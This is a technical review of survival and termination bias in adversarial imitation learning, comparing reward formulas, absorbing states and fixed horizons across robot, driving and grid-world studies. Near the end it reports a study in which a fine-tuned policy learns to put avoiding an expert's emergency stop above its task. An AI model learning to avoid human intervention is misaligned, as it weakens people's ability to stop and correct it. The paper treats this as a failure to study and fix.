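DAC, which was designed to learn the value of termination, did far worse on Humanoid than IQ-Learn, which fixes that value at zero. One explanation is that zero lies between IQ-Learn's two reward targets, so the reward favours termination only while the learner's steps look unlike the expert's. A learner that gets through this early period is rewarded for staying up. The choice of variant may also have helped IQ-Learn. According to Al-Hafez and colleagues, the original code has two versions of IQ-Learn and uses different ones for different tasks. The version that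 did better in their tests treats every state the learner visits as a possible starting state, which penalises states near a fall more heavily.

### Collisions and arrivals in high-speed flight

*RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses LS-IQ to train a drone to fly fast through forests. The drone receives a depth image, its own speed and orientation, and the direction of the goal, and it plans ten waypoints covering the next second. The expert it learns to imitate is a planning program with a full map of the obstacles. Training episodes end when the drone hits something or reaches the goal, so terminations are frequent and can mean either failure or success.

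Kim and colleagues started with a version of LS-IQ that learned the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping from the critic's own estimates. They found that this often made training unstable, and switched to setting the value to r_A/(1 − γ). The published LS-IQ already does this, so the finding supports the original design.

Their second change departs from it. With r_max at 2, the drone received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. They therefore lowered the absorbing reward for expert data to 0, which brings back the old zero for the expert's endings, and kept −2 for the learner's. If a drone arrives at the goal exactly as the expert does, the average of the two targets is now about −100, compared with 0 in the symmetric version. In principle, the drone should therefore delay its arrival, but there was no sign of this in the flights.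 In the sparsest forest, it travelled 64 metres on average towards a goal 60 metres away.

They compared the result with their bootstrapped version of LS-IQ and with behavioural cloning, using 30 simulated flights at each tree density. The scores below measure average progress towards the goal. The paper gives them in metres, but they must be percentages, since some exceed the distance to the goal.

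| Trees per square metre | Behavioural cloning | LS-IQ, bootstrapped | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/80 | 48 | 58 | 91 |
| 1/50 | 43 | 46 | 85 |
| 1/30 | 37 | 33 | 79 |
| 1/25 | 24 | 32 | 58 |

The last two methods share a network and all other settings, so the large gap between them comes from the treatment of absorbing states. But Kim and colleagues made both changes at once, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The second change may have mattered more, because it gives the drone information that was missing from the demonstrations, namely that an ending is never better than neutral.

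The demonstrations may have caused the problem that this change solved. Kim and colleagues list as a limitation that some of their expert data are fragments rather than complete flights from start to goal. If the program treated the end of a fragment as a termination, an r_max of 2 would have assigned a value of 200 to the state where the fragment stopped, even if that was right beside a tree.

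## Rewards that can take either sign, and episodes that can end in several ways

Kim and colleagues had to set separate values by hand for a drone that crashes and one that arrives. Jena and colleagues propose the simpler approach of keeping the old convention that termination is worth zero and switching to the logit reward. They call any reward that can take either sign "neutral" and conclude that neutral rewards overcome both survival bias and termination bias.

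That definition is too broad to support the conclusion. The logit reward plus 5 and the logit reward minus 5 can also take any positive or negative value, yet they favour very different episode lengths in a task that can end early. The case for the logit reward must therefore depend on its zero being at D = 1/2 and on what the learner can gain by looping or quitting.

### The argument from an oracle

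Jena and colleagues reuse the idealised oracle from their argument against the positive reward, with one change. A wrong action now earns −R instead of zero, because the logit reward is symmetric around D = 1/2. The comparison is otherwise the same. Counted from the last of the expert's p steps, finishing earns R, and alternating for ever between a wrong action and a right one earns

−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

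At γ = 0.99 this is about −0.50R. Alternating is worse than finishing for every discount factor, whereas under the positive reward it was better for every discount factor above 0.618.

A learner that quits, ending the episode within p steps without copying the expert exactly, must end it on a wrong action. At best, it takes p − 1 right actions and then the wrong one, which gives a return 2γ^(p−1)R lower than the expert's.

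The algebra is correct, but each half of the argument depends on a strong assumption. In the loop, the learner can take only one right action after each wrong one before it must take another wrong action or finish. The argument about quitting compares quitting with following the expert perfectly, which an untrained learner cannot do.

### One mistake that undoes four good steps

Take a task of five steps in which one wrong action returns the learner to the start, as when a robot arm drops a block it has nearly finished carrying. The learner takes the first four steps correctly, drops the block, and repeats. Each cycle has four rewards of R and one of −R, so the return is

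R · (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ − γ⁴) / (1 − γ⁵) ≈ 60.8R

at γ = 0.99. Finishing gives 4.9R. The loop has the lower average reward, about 0.61R per discounted step against R for the expert, and the higher return, which is survival bias exactly as defined for the positive reward.

Even a smaller setback can make looping worth more than finishing. If one wrong action lets the learner repeat just two right ones, looping forever from the last state before the goal is worth about 32.7R, while finishing is worth R. Taking a single detour and then finishing is worth more than finishing immediately for any discount factor above about 0.81. The rewards and penalties of a loop cancel only in the case that Jena and colleagues analyse, where there is one right action for each wrong one.

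A larger penalty would also prevent the loop. In the five-step task, the penalty for the wrong action would have to be about 3.85R. A real discriminator could supply that, since the logit reward is unbounded in both directions. If it gives the expert's steps a D of 0.7, it would have to give the wrong action a D below about 0.04. This is quite plausible for an action the expert never takes, but it depends on the discriminator's confidence, which the symmetric oracle doesn't model.

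### What retraining the discriminator changes

A better reply to the counterexample is that a discriminator changes, unlike the oracle. Chirra and colleagues describe the logit reward as encouraging pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and equally penalising pairs that the learner visits more often. A learner that repeats the expert's early steps should therefore soon stop receiving reward for them.

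Suppose the learner in the five-step task goes round the loop k times on average before it finishes. Without discounting, each of the first four steps makes up a fifth of both the expert's data and the learner's, so an optimal discriminator gives them D = 1/2 and a logit reward of zero. The final step is k + 1 times as common in the expert's data, so its reward is log(k + 1). The wrong action never appears in the expert's data, so it gets the lowest reward the program allows.

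An agent that repeats the loop then incurs the penalty for the wrong action, earns nothing on the repeated steps, and delays the reward for finishing, so it no longer has an incentive to loop. Under the positive reward, the same four steps would still earn log 2 each, or about 2.8 per loop, however long training lasted.

The logit reward's advantage over the positive reward comes from retraining the discriminator, so it disappears if somebody freezes the discriminator and reuses it as a reward function. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL for this kind of reuse. In *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020) train an AIRL reward on a small set of game levels, keep a version from before the end of training, and use it to train a new agent on levels that were not used to train the reward. If that agent finds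 a loop that yields positive total reward, no later update will lower the reward.

They avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. When the agent reaches a terminal state, the program repeats the last timestep until the episode reaches full length. In the five-step example, an agent that reached the goal and kept earning R there would get a total of 100R over an endless episode, more than the 60.8R from looping.

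### Quitting before the learner has learned anything

The premise about quitting fails at the start of training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the discriminator can easily tell the learner from the expert at that stage, and that the learner's logit rewards are mostly negative.

Suppose that D is 0.1 on the learner's ordinary steps and 0.01 on a fall that ends the episode. The logit reward is then −2.20 for an ordinary step and −4.60 for the fall. Two more steps of bad walking total −4.40, which is slightly better than the fall, but three total −6.60, so a learner that expects to keep walking badly gets a higher total reward by falling at once. The two formulas nearly coincide when D is low, so the negative reward gives almost the same numbers, and the logit reward has much the same termination bias at this stage.

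The bias can last surprisingly long because, with an optimal discriminator, the learner's average logit reward stays below zero until the learner matches the expert. For 1,000 steps to bring a smaller penalty than the 4.60 for a single fall, the average reward has to be above −0.046 per step, which corresponds to a D of about 0.49. The learner may still escape the bias sooner, since some of its steps will have a D above 1/2 and it can learn to take more of them, but only if it survives long enough to find them.

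In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained a driver model with AIRL on recordings of real vehicles at roundabouts, junctions and merging lanes. With the plain logit reward, the simulated vehicles left the track immediately, which ended their episodes and stopped the negative rewards.

Chirra and colleagues compared the formulas over 16 random seeds, with all other settings the same. On simulated robots whose episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, the logit reward did slightly better than GAIL's positive reward. On the small arcade games Asterix and Breakout, where episodes could end early, the logit and negative rewards both did badly. They think this is probably because both formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourage the learner to end the game. The games and robots also differ in other ways, so the comparison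 does not isolate episode length, but early termination would explain why both rewards did badly.

They also measured the log-ratio log(ρ_E/ρ_π) in a third game, Space Invaders, while training with two other rewards. A large share of the values lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. An optimal discriminator's logit reward equals this log-ratio, so a learner with similar behaviour would receive a negative reward on most of its steps.

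### One absorbing state for every kind of ending

DAC learns a reward for the absorbing state, which should correct the incentive to quit. But it sends the learner to the same absorbing state after every ending, even in tasks where only some endings count as success. Jena and colleagues argue that if much of the return comes from that state, the learner may not distinguish the expert's ending from any other, as long as it spends the right amount of time there.

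This is not strictly true, because DAC still scores the last step before the absorbing state. If the expert always opens the red door and the learner opens the blue one, both reach the same absorbing state by different steps, and the discriminator can give the learner's step a very low D. To match the expert's full occupancy, the learner would have to open the red door.

The objection is stronger when it concerns amounts. With γ = 0.99, the last live step of a 10-step episode makes up about 0.9% of the total discounted occupancy, and the absorbing state makes up about 90%. The learner loses reward only once by opening the wrong door, but it receives any reward in the absorbing state at every step from then on.

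Suppose that the learner has been slow, so that the absorbing state earns 1.53 per step, as it did for the expert who stopped after 10 steps and the learner who stopped after 50. The learner can open the wrong door on step 3, at D = 0.01, or the right door on step 10, at D = 0.9. If its other live steps earn nothing, the returns are

- wrong door: −4.5 + 148.8 = 144.3
- right door: 2.0 + 138.7 = 140.7

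The wrong door wins because the large reward starts seven steps sooner.

This would not last with a well-trained discriminator. If the learner's episodes shrank to three steps, the absorbing state would become more common in its data than in the expert's, and the reward there would fall to about −1.01. Once the learner's episodes matched the expert's in length, that reward would be zero, and the reward at the last live step would determine which door the learner opens. But before then, the learner may alternate for a long time between finishing too slowly and too quickly, and during the slow periods it learns to open whichever door is nearest.

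DAC makes this problem worse than necessary because it blanks every feature of the absorbing state except the indicator, which removes all information about how the episode ended. The conservation law that makes DAC work also holds with several absorbing states, or with one for each final observation.

The fixed-length episodes of Sestini and colleagues come close to this. Their main test is a maze of two or three connected rooms with a 30-step limit. An expert who reaches the goal in 12 steps contributes another 18 copies of its last timestep, and the discriminator scores each copy by its contents. If a wrong ending came on step 3 and every copy of it had D = 0.01, it would lower the learner's return by about 106 over the remaining 27 steps, on top of the 4.5 that DAC's learner loses. The method only helps if the repeated timestep shows what went wrong, and the maze cannot test this because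 it has only one kind of terminal state. With 40 demonstrations the method nearly matched the expert's performance there, but that result also depends on several other changes to AIRL.

Jena and colleagues, like Wang, object to having to modify the environment, which may be impossible if the programmer can only use a fixed interface. They add that DAC may learn more slowly because it has to match one more state.

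### Success rates in five grid worlds

To test their claims, Jena and colleagues used five small grid worlds. Two of them can end only in success (apart from the time limit):

- Empty: the learner walks to a green square.
- DoorKey: it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to the square.

The other three can also end in failure:

- GoToDoor: there are four doors of different colours, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts.
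- RedBlueDoors: the learner should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode in either case.
- DistShift: the learner must cross a room to the goal without touching lava, and either ends the episode.

The expert, a trained policy, supplied 1,000 episodes of about ten steps each. The program moved objects and changed colours between episodes, so the learner could not succeed by memorising a route. In two sets of runs, the researchers fixed D at 0.5, so the learner received a constant reward and no information from the expert. The table gives the fraction of episodes in which the learner completed the task.

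| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

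The fixed negative reward shows the effect of termination bias alone. A learner trained with it solves Empty every time, because reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties. It never succeeds in RedBlueDoors, presumably because the quickest way to stop them is to open the blue door first. In GoToDoor, the paper's text gives a success rate of 0.25, which a learner would get by always opening the nearest door, but the paper's table gives 0.38.

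DAC's score of 0.26 in GoToDoor is the best evidence for the objection to a single absorbing state, because it is almost exactly the rate for a learner that ignores colour. But DAC succeeds in at least 70% of episodes in RedBlueDoors and DistShift, so it can often distinguish good endings from bad ones.

The logit reward has or ties for the highest score in every column, but its lead over the negative reward is small. Each cell covers 60 episodes, 20 from each of three random seeds. The lead is about five episodes in RedBlueDoors and two or three in GoToDoor. The spread that the paper reports beside each score is calculated over individual successes and failures, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. With three runs per method, one bad run could account for most of these gaps.

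The comparison with DAC has larger gaps and a different weakness. Jena and colleagues wrote their own on-policy version, arguing that an off-policy method has an unfair advantage over on-policy ones. This is reasonable for comparing speed, but it means they did not test the published algorithm. Their version was slower than the other methods in Empty and DoorKey, and they suspect that learning the terminal reward slows it down. They also don't say which reward formula it used. If it was the positive one, the table compares two formulas as well as two treatments of the ending. The obvious missing case is the logit reward with a learned absorbing reward, a combination that later did well for Orsini and colleagues.

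The choice of tasks also favours the logit reward. In all five grid worlds the expert finishes in about ten steps, so an early push to end the episode sends the learner towards the doors and goals. None of them is a survival task, where the same push does harm. The counterexample also requires single mistakes that undo several good steps, and these are rare here because a learner that turns the wrong way can usually turn back with one action. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's: on short tasks with a retrained discriminator, the logit reward avoids the loops that make the positive reward fail, and is probably somewhat better than the negative reward at avoiding wrong endings.

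### Adding 5 to keep simulated drivers on the road

Konstantinidis and colleagues worked on a survival task, and added a constant c = 5 to the logit reward at every step to keep vehicles from leaving the track. With their discount factor of γ = 0.95, this is equivalent to a penalty of c/(1 − γ) = 100 for ending the episode. Over ten simulated seconds, the trained drivers collided in 0.65% of cases and left the track in 0.23%, compared with 10.6% and 5.9% for a behavioural-cloning model.

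A fixed constant may be too small for a strong discriminator, a problem that the same group took up in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (December 2025). Adding 5 to an average logit reward of −1 gives 4, so the learner gains by surviving, but adding 5 to −6 gives −1, so it gains by crashing. A better discriminator can therefore produce worse drivers, and experiments with different discriminators are hard to compare.

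The solution is to recompute the constant in every training epoch n:

c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n)

Here r_mean(n) is the average logit reward of the learner's samples in that epoch, and r_target is a number the researchers choose. With a target of 9, an average of −1 gives an offset of 10, and an average of −6 gives an offset of 15. The offset is largest when the discriminator most easily distinguishes the learner's samples from the expert's, which is when the incentive to end the episode early would otherwise be strongest.

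(Sestini and colleagues rescale their rewards to have a mean of zero, to keep training stable. This includes an adaptive offset with a target of zero. In an episode that could end early, it would make an average step worth exactly as much as termination. Since all their episodes have the same length, it has no such effect.)

The group tested the adaptive offset by training one of its earlier driver models, GraphAIRL, both with c = 5 and with the new rule. The targets were 9 for DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings made mostly in Germany, and 33 for INTERACTION, a public data set from three countries. Displacement error is the distance between the simulated road user and the real one after ten seconds. The collision figures cover collisions between vehicles.

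| Trained on | Tested on | Offset | Displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) | Off track (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | DeepScenario | fixed | 7.86 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| DeepScenario | DeepScenario | adaptive | 7.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| INTERACTION | INTERACTION | fixed | 8.51 | 1.38 | 0.36 |
| INTERACTION | INTERACTION | adaptive | 9.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| DeepScenario | INTERACTION | fixed | 16.05 | 5.54 | 4.12 |
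| DeepScenario | INTERACTION | adaptive | 14.44 | 3.24 | 3.89 |

Collisions fell by between 39% and 49% in all three comparisons, but on INTERACTION the simulated vehicles also ended up half a metre further from the real ones. This increase is a little over twice the standard error for seven seeds, so it is probably real.

These results do not show that the adaptation itself caused the improvement. The drivers trained with the fixed offset, c = 5, received less than 5 per step on average because the average logit was negative, while those trained with the adaptive offset received an average of 9 or 33. A fixed offset of 15 or 40 might have worked just as well, but the table includes no such run. The adaptive rule does have a practical advantage, since nobody has to guess how accurate the discriminator will be.

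### Does the offset leave the best policy unchanged?

In both papers, the group states that the constant encourages survival without changing the optimal behaviour. The later paper's wording is "without altering the policy's optimal behavior w.r.t. the discriminator". This is correct for the average reward per step but false in general for the return, which the driver learns to maximise. A constant c adds c·M(π) to the return, and M(π) depends on the policy whenever a driver can crash.

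It is also nearly true for the return in one special case. Real drivers in these recordings almost never crash, so a perfect imitator would have the highest possible average reward and nearly the longest possible episodes. For any positive c, no policy could achieve a much higher return. A large offset would therefore do little harm to a learner that could imitate perfectly.

The learners in these experiments are still seven to nine metres away from the real road users after ten seconds, and when a learner is imperfect, the offset affects which imperfections training favours. Suppose that a realistic driver has an average logit reward of −1 and an expected discounted episode length of 18.0, while an over-cautious driver has an average of −1.5 and a length of 18.4. The maximum length is about 18.5 for 50 steps at γ = 0.95. Adding 5 to the reward at each step gives returns of 72.0 for the realistic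 driver and 64.4 for the cautious one. Adding 33 gives 576.0 and 579.6, so the cautious driver has the higher return. The order changes when the offset passes 24.

The group's sweep over targets directly tests whether the offset affects the best policy. The researchers trained their new driver model with every odd-numbered target from 1 to 39, using five seeds for each, and measured the results on separate validation data. Higher targets generally kept making the drivers more robust, with the largest gains at the low end, while the displacement error first fell and then rose. On DeepScenario, the error has a clear turning point at a target of 9. If the offset had no effect on the best policy, behaviour should have settled once the target was high enough to stop drivers from quitting. The researchers interpret the rise in error as a shift in priority from realism to robustness, which is hard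 to reconcile with their remark about optimal behaviour.

The pattern looks more like the trade-off in the example above than the result of the estimation problems that a large constant causes, though those might explain part of the rise. Poor estimates should also make the drivers worse at avoiding collisions, and the drivers generally became better at it. The training method may add to the trade-off by normalising the advantages, which estimate how much better each action is than the policy's usual behaviour. If the reward lost by crashing takes up more of the normalised scale, less of it is left for the discriminator's preferences.

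The sweep also shows that the target carries information about the task. The researchers chose values of 9 on one data set and 33 on the other as the best compromise between position and robustness. They selected their final models using a score that divides the displacement error by one minus the collision and off-track rates. The tuning therefore adds the knowledge that crashes are bad to whatever the discriminator learns from the recordings.

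### An offset in the other direction

For tasks that end only in success, the useful offset is negative. Scherer and colleagues describe how coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL) applies one. CSIL clones the expert's behaviour, without a discriminator, and then rewards actions to which the cloned policy assigns a higher probability than a uniform prior does. These rewards can be positive, which brings back survival bias. CSIL therefore subtracts the largest reward its formula can give from the reward at every step, so that no reward is above zero.

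To have a largest reward, the method needs a limit on how certain the cloned policy can be. Its designers add a small constant σ²_min to the variance of the predicted action. A normal distribution with that variance has a peak density of 1/√(2πσ²_min), and a uniform prior between −1 and 1 has a density of 1/2. The log of their ratio gives the bound, per action dimension:

r ≤ −½ log(πσ²_min/2)

plus a term for the function that keeps actions within their range. For σ²_min = 0.01 the main term is 2.08, and for σ²_min = 0.0001 it is 4.38. If the cloned policy's own uncertainty is well above either value, its rewards hardly change, but subtracting the bound now makes every step 2.3 worse. A number that is there to keep a logarithm finite also sets how urgently the robot tries to finish.

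Neither a positive nor a negative offset helps in a task with several endings, because a constant per step encourages or discourages all of them equally. In the first driving study, the simulator removed vehicles that reached the end of their route as well as those that crashed. If the training code counted both as termination, an offset of 5 gave drivers a reason to avoid arriving. In GoToDoor, a negative offset instead rewards the learner for opening the nearest door. DAC's single absorbing state at least lets the discriminator learn whether ending is good or bad, while an offset determines this before training starts.

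## How much imitation performance comes from the bias and not from the expert

If a reward formula can favour long or short episodes before training starts, a good benchmark score may depend little on the demonstrations. Experimenters can test this by removing either the expert or the bias while keeping the other, but the two kinds of experiment lead to different conclusions.

### Hopper without demonstrations

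Kostrikov and colleagues ran Hopper with an untrained discriminator and no expert recordings. The learner received a reward of log 2, or 0.69, for every step until it fell, and it reached a return of around 1,000.

Standing still is enough to explain that score. Hopper's true reward includes one point for every step that the robot stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still throughout would score about 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues do not describe how their robot moved, so it may have hopped a little.

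The same calculation works for other walking robots. The table uses the expert and random scores that Orsini and colleagues published for their experiments, and leaves out the small penalty for using the motors. A normalised score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert.

| Robot | True reward per step for staying up | Expert's return | Normalised score for standing still for 1,000 steps |
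|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 2,798 | 0.35 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 4,118 | 0.24 |
| Ant | 1 | 5,637 | 0.19 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 9,115 | 0.54 |

A learner that discovered nothing except how to avoid falling would average about a third of expert performance on these four robots.

Kostrikov and colleagues add that their learner without demonstrations did better than behavioural cloning. This is weaker evidence against behavioural cloning than it seems, because they kept only every twentieth step of the recordings. They note that behavioural cloning competes well with GAIL when it gets the full recordings.

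They also conclude that it is difficult to credit GAIL's results to its learned reward, since reinforcement learning can often solve such a task with any strictly positive reward. "Solve" is too strong, because in their own results a constant reward earned only a third of the expert's score. A constant reward can teach a robot to stay up, but it contains no information about hopping forward, and it doesn't explain the other two thirds of the score.

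### The same recordings with other formulas

Wang kept the expert and varied the formula. Besides D, e^D and the positive and negative rewards, the study tried four more with GAIL and the same five recordings:

| Reward | Range | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D² | 0 to 1 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| √D | 0 to 1 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
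| Logit | any value | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| −1/D | below −1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.91 |

The choice of formula mattered almost only where the learner could end an episode early. The best and worst of the eight formulas differ by 1.1 in Ant, where it can, but by less than 0.04 in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where it cannot.

The logit reward's failures are consistent with its negative average at the start of training, but they also depend on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the logit reward did very well when Wang trained the policy with TD3 but poorly with PPO, while the negative reward failed with both. So a reward that can go below zero does not always lead the agent to end episodes early, and nobody has shown why it didn't with TD3 here.

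These scores also show that it makes little sense to ask what fraction of a result comes from the bias, because the effects of the bias and the expert are not additive. On Hopper, a positive constant with no expert reaches about 0.35. Expert recordings reach 0.00 with the negative reward and 1.01 with the positive reward. If the effects were additive, the last score would be about 0.35. The runs come from different papers with different experts, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. The robot has to stay up before it can learn anything about hopping from the discriminator, so an incentive to fall removes the expert's contribution as well as the survival bonus.

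### Switching the absorbing state on and off

Giving a survival task a negative reward replaces survival bias with termination bias. A fairer test is to correct the bias and see what changes. Orsini and colleagues did this on a much larger scale.

They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable settings, including the reward formula and the absorbing state. They first tried 12,083 random combinations of settings on each of ten tasks. They then dropped the options that clearly did badly, including the reward formula that Ghasemipour and colleagues designed for forward KL, and tried another 25,334 combinations per task. Because the program drew each setting independently, a comparison between two reward formulas averages over many choices of network size, learning rate and other settings.

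Each run's score is its average over ten evaluations spread across training, so learning early raises the score. The result reported for each formula is the 95th percentile over all runs, which is roughly what a researcher would get by trying 13 random combinations and keeping the best.

With the absorbing state on, the positive reward no longer performed best on the survival tasks, and it did worse than the other two formulas on Humanoid and the pen task. The negative reward came close to the logit reward in performance. Orsini and colleagues infer that, without the absorbing state, learning "is driven to a large extent by the reward bias".

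That is a reasonable reading, but the positive reward's lead could also disappear because learners with the other rewards improve, which is mostly what the theory predicts. When the expert never falls, adding an absorbing state barely changes the positive reward, but it removes the incentive to end episodes early under the negative and logit rewards. If the theory is right, the comparison measures how much termination bias had lowered performance with those two rewards. It does not show that learners with the positive reward had been ignoring the expert.

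### Human demonstrations change the ranking

The positive reward did best on the human recordings of the door and hammer tasks. Survival bias cannot be the reason, because all of the learner's episodes lasted 200 steps.

Orsini and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the divergences that the rewards correspond to. The positive reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded, and the logit reward to the reverse KL, which becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state that the expert never visits. The human episodes varied in length, and some exceeded 200 steps, so the learner may be unable to match them exactly. A bounded penalty for unavoidable differences would then do less harm than an unbounded one. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tasks and nobody tested it separately.

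Whatever the reason, the result is a warning against explaining every success of the positive reward by its sign.

The hammer task also gives reason to doubt the scores. The best final result from human demonstrations was 5.55, where 1 is the demonstrators' own level. The human recordings averaged only 3,071 points, against 12,794 for recordings from a trained policy, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the human recordings show failed attempts. Imitation benchmarks usually measure the task's true reward, which a learner can raise without becoming more like the expert, so a score of 5.55 does not mean that the learner copied its demonstrators more closely. Survival bias improves scores on walking robots in the same way, because the true reward in those tasks rewards staying up.

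### Two tasks that differ only in sign

*DERAIL* includes a pair of tasks in which the learner has almost nothing to learn except whether to stay in the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An episode lasts at most ten steps, and the learner can end it early only from the second state. In both tasks, the imitation learners get demonstrations from an optimal expert, so the data always include the right choice.

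The suite sets a random policy to 0 and an optimal one to 1. If the learner starts in the first state, the possible behaviours score as follows:

| Behaviour | Average live steps | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the episode at the first chance | 2 | −0.31 | 1 |
| Acts at random | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Never ends the episode | 10 | 1 | −3.27 |

(*DERAIL* cuts off scores below −1, to keep them in a range similar to those of its other tasks.)

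Its experiments covered three public implementations of GAIL, each trained for 500,000 steps with 15 random seeds. The exact scores appear only as a chart, but the pattern is clear from the description:

| Implementation of GAIL | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| imitation library | expert level | worse than random |
| Stable Baselines | expert level | worse than random |
| Justin Fu's inverse_rl | worse than random | expert level |

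All three programs have the same name and cite the same paper, but they fail on opposite tasks. A researcher who downloads "GAIL" as a baseline for a survival task could get a strong one or a useless one, depending on whose code it is.

The failures on EarlyTerm− involve the same kind of detour before the goal as in the three-state example. The failure on EarlyTerm+ is easiest to understand if the third program uses log D as its reward, although *DERAIL* describes that reward only as negatively biased. Once in the second state, a learner that copies the expert perfectly has nine steps left and receives a reward of −log 2 for each, or about −6.2 in total without discounting. Leaving gives a higher return unless D for that move is below 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. The expert never leaves in this version, so a fully trained discriminator should assign the move a value below this threshold, but a regularised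 one may not.

*DERAIL* also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips, and its results ranged from random to expert level depending on the seed. The clips all had the same length and every step had the same true reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The reward network kept its initial values, and the learner did well whenever those happened to have the right sign. Random initialization can therefore produce expert performance on this task, because the right sign is enough.

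An algorithm has to succeed on both tasks to show that it is free of the bias. Larger benchmarks rarely include this check. In the experiments of Orsini and colleagues and of Wang, ending early is bad in every task that allows it, so an implementation with a survival bias would look excellent in both sets of experiments.

### What a termination rule gives away

The maintainers of the imitation library, which Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues describe in *imitation* (2022), think that correcting the reward formula is not enough. (Gleave, Toyer and Russell worked on both the library and *DERAIL*.) They object to the benchmark because its hand-written termination rule contains information that helps the learner whatever formula it uses. An absorbing state only gives every algorithm equal access to that information.

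In Hopper with an absorbing state and an expert that never falls, the indicator feature is 1 after every fall and never 1 in the expert's data. The discriminator can therefore use this feature to detect falls, without learning from the joint angles which poses are bad. This gives the learner the designer's judgement that a pose is hopeless, as an unambiguous label as soon as the fall occurs.

With a fixed horizon, the robot that falls on step 50 lies on the ground for the remaining 950 steps, which make up 95% of its episode. The discriminator has to learn from the observations alone that the expert does not do this. Every policy also has the same M(π), so a fixed horizon removes both the leak and the bias, whereas an absorbing state is meant to remove only the bias.

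The maintainers therefore recommend evaluating imitation and reward-learning algorithms only on tasks with a fixed horizon. By default, their library raises an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference-learning method on episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning and DAgger, which asks the expert to label the states that the learner visits, are exempt. Both learn from single transitions, so they cannot exploit the end of an episode. A sister project, seals, provides versions of the standard robot tasks without the side channels, including episode boundaries.

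A user can override the error by setting a flag, and the maintainers list three situations where that may be appropriate:

- studying the bias itself, for example by comparing fixed and variable horizons;
- automated tests that only check whether an algorithm still runs;
- tasks where the termination rule is trivial and the behaviour is complex, as when a robot hand solves a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. They add that a paper should then disclose the side channel prominently.

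Whether the leak matters depends on how much of the task the termination rule describes. The rule describes the whole task in CartPole, but for a walking robot it covers staying upright but not walking. Staying upright alone earns between a fifth and a half of the expert's score on Orsini and colleagues' scale.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that termination can strongly affect a policy even without a classifier. It studies how to fine-tune an existing policy when an expert can press an emergency stop, which ends the episode. In one experiment, the reward for interventions was zero throughout, but the policy still learned to put avoiding the stop above everything else, because termination cut off the positive return from the other terms in its objective. It drifted away from the original policy, which it was supposed to stay close to, and its success rate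 collapsed. The paper's remedy is to treat the stop as truncation, so that the value of the next state still counts.

Fixing the horizon can also worsen performance, as Chirra and colleagues found with their arcade games. This would be expected if the termination rule had been helping, but long stretches of pointless data after a lost game might also make training harder. And somebody who wants a working robot, rather than a fair comparison of algorithms, has no reason to throw away a useful signal. The maintainers' argument is about evaluation, where it seems to me right in substance.

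There is little direct evidence of how much the leak improves performance. IQ-Learn came close to expert level on Hopper, Walker and Ant in its own paper, but when Chirra and colleagues ran its official code in their own comparison, its normalised scores were between −0.32 and 0.03. The loss of a termination signal is probably not the main reason, because IQ-Learn did just as badly on HalfCheetah, where no version of the task ends the episode after a fall.

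### A reward formula found by search

The most recent attempt to improve the conversion of D into reward left the job to a language model. Chirra and colleagues started with the positive, negative and logit rewards and the forward-KL formula of Ghasemipour and colleagues. They repeatedly gave GPT-4.1-mini two formulas with their scores and asked for a better one. Each candidate then trained a policy from scratch on Space Invaders, one of the small arcade games, where episodes vary in length. The candidate's score was the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, a measure of how far one distribution has to move to become the other. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

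r = σ(ℓ) · ½[tanh(ℓ) + 1]

where ℓ is the discriminator's logit and σ(ℓ) is D. The second factor equals σ(2ℓ), so the formula can be written with D alone:

r = D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²)

One alternative to GAIL's positive reward lies between 0 and 1, and a perfect imitator earns 0.25 per step. On Space Invaders, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised return by 12.5% compared with GAIL's positive reward.

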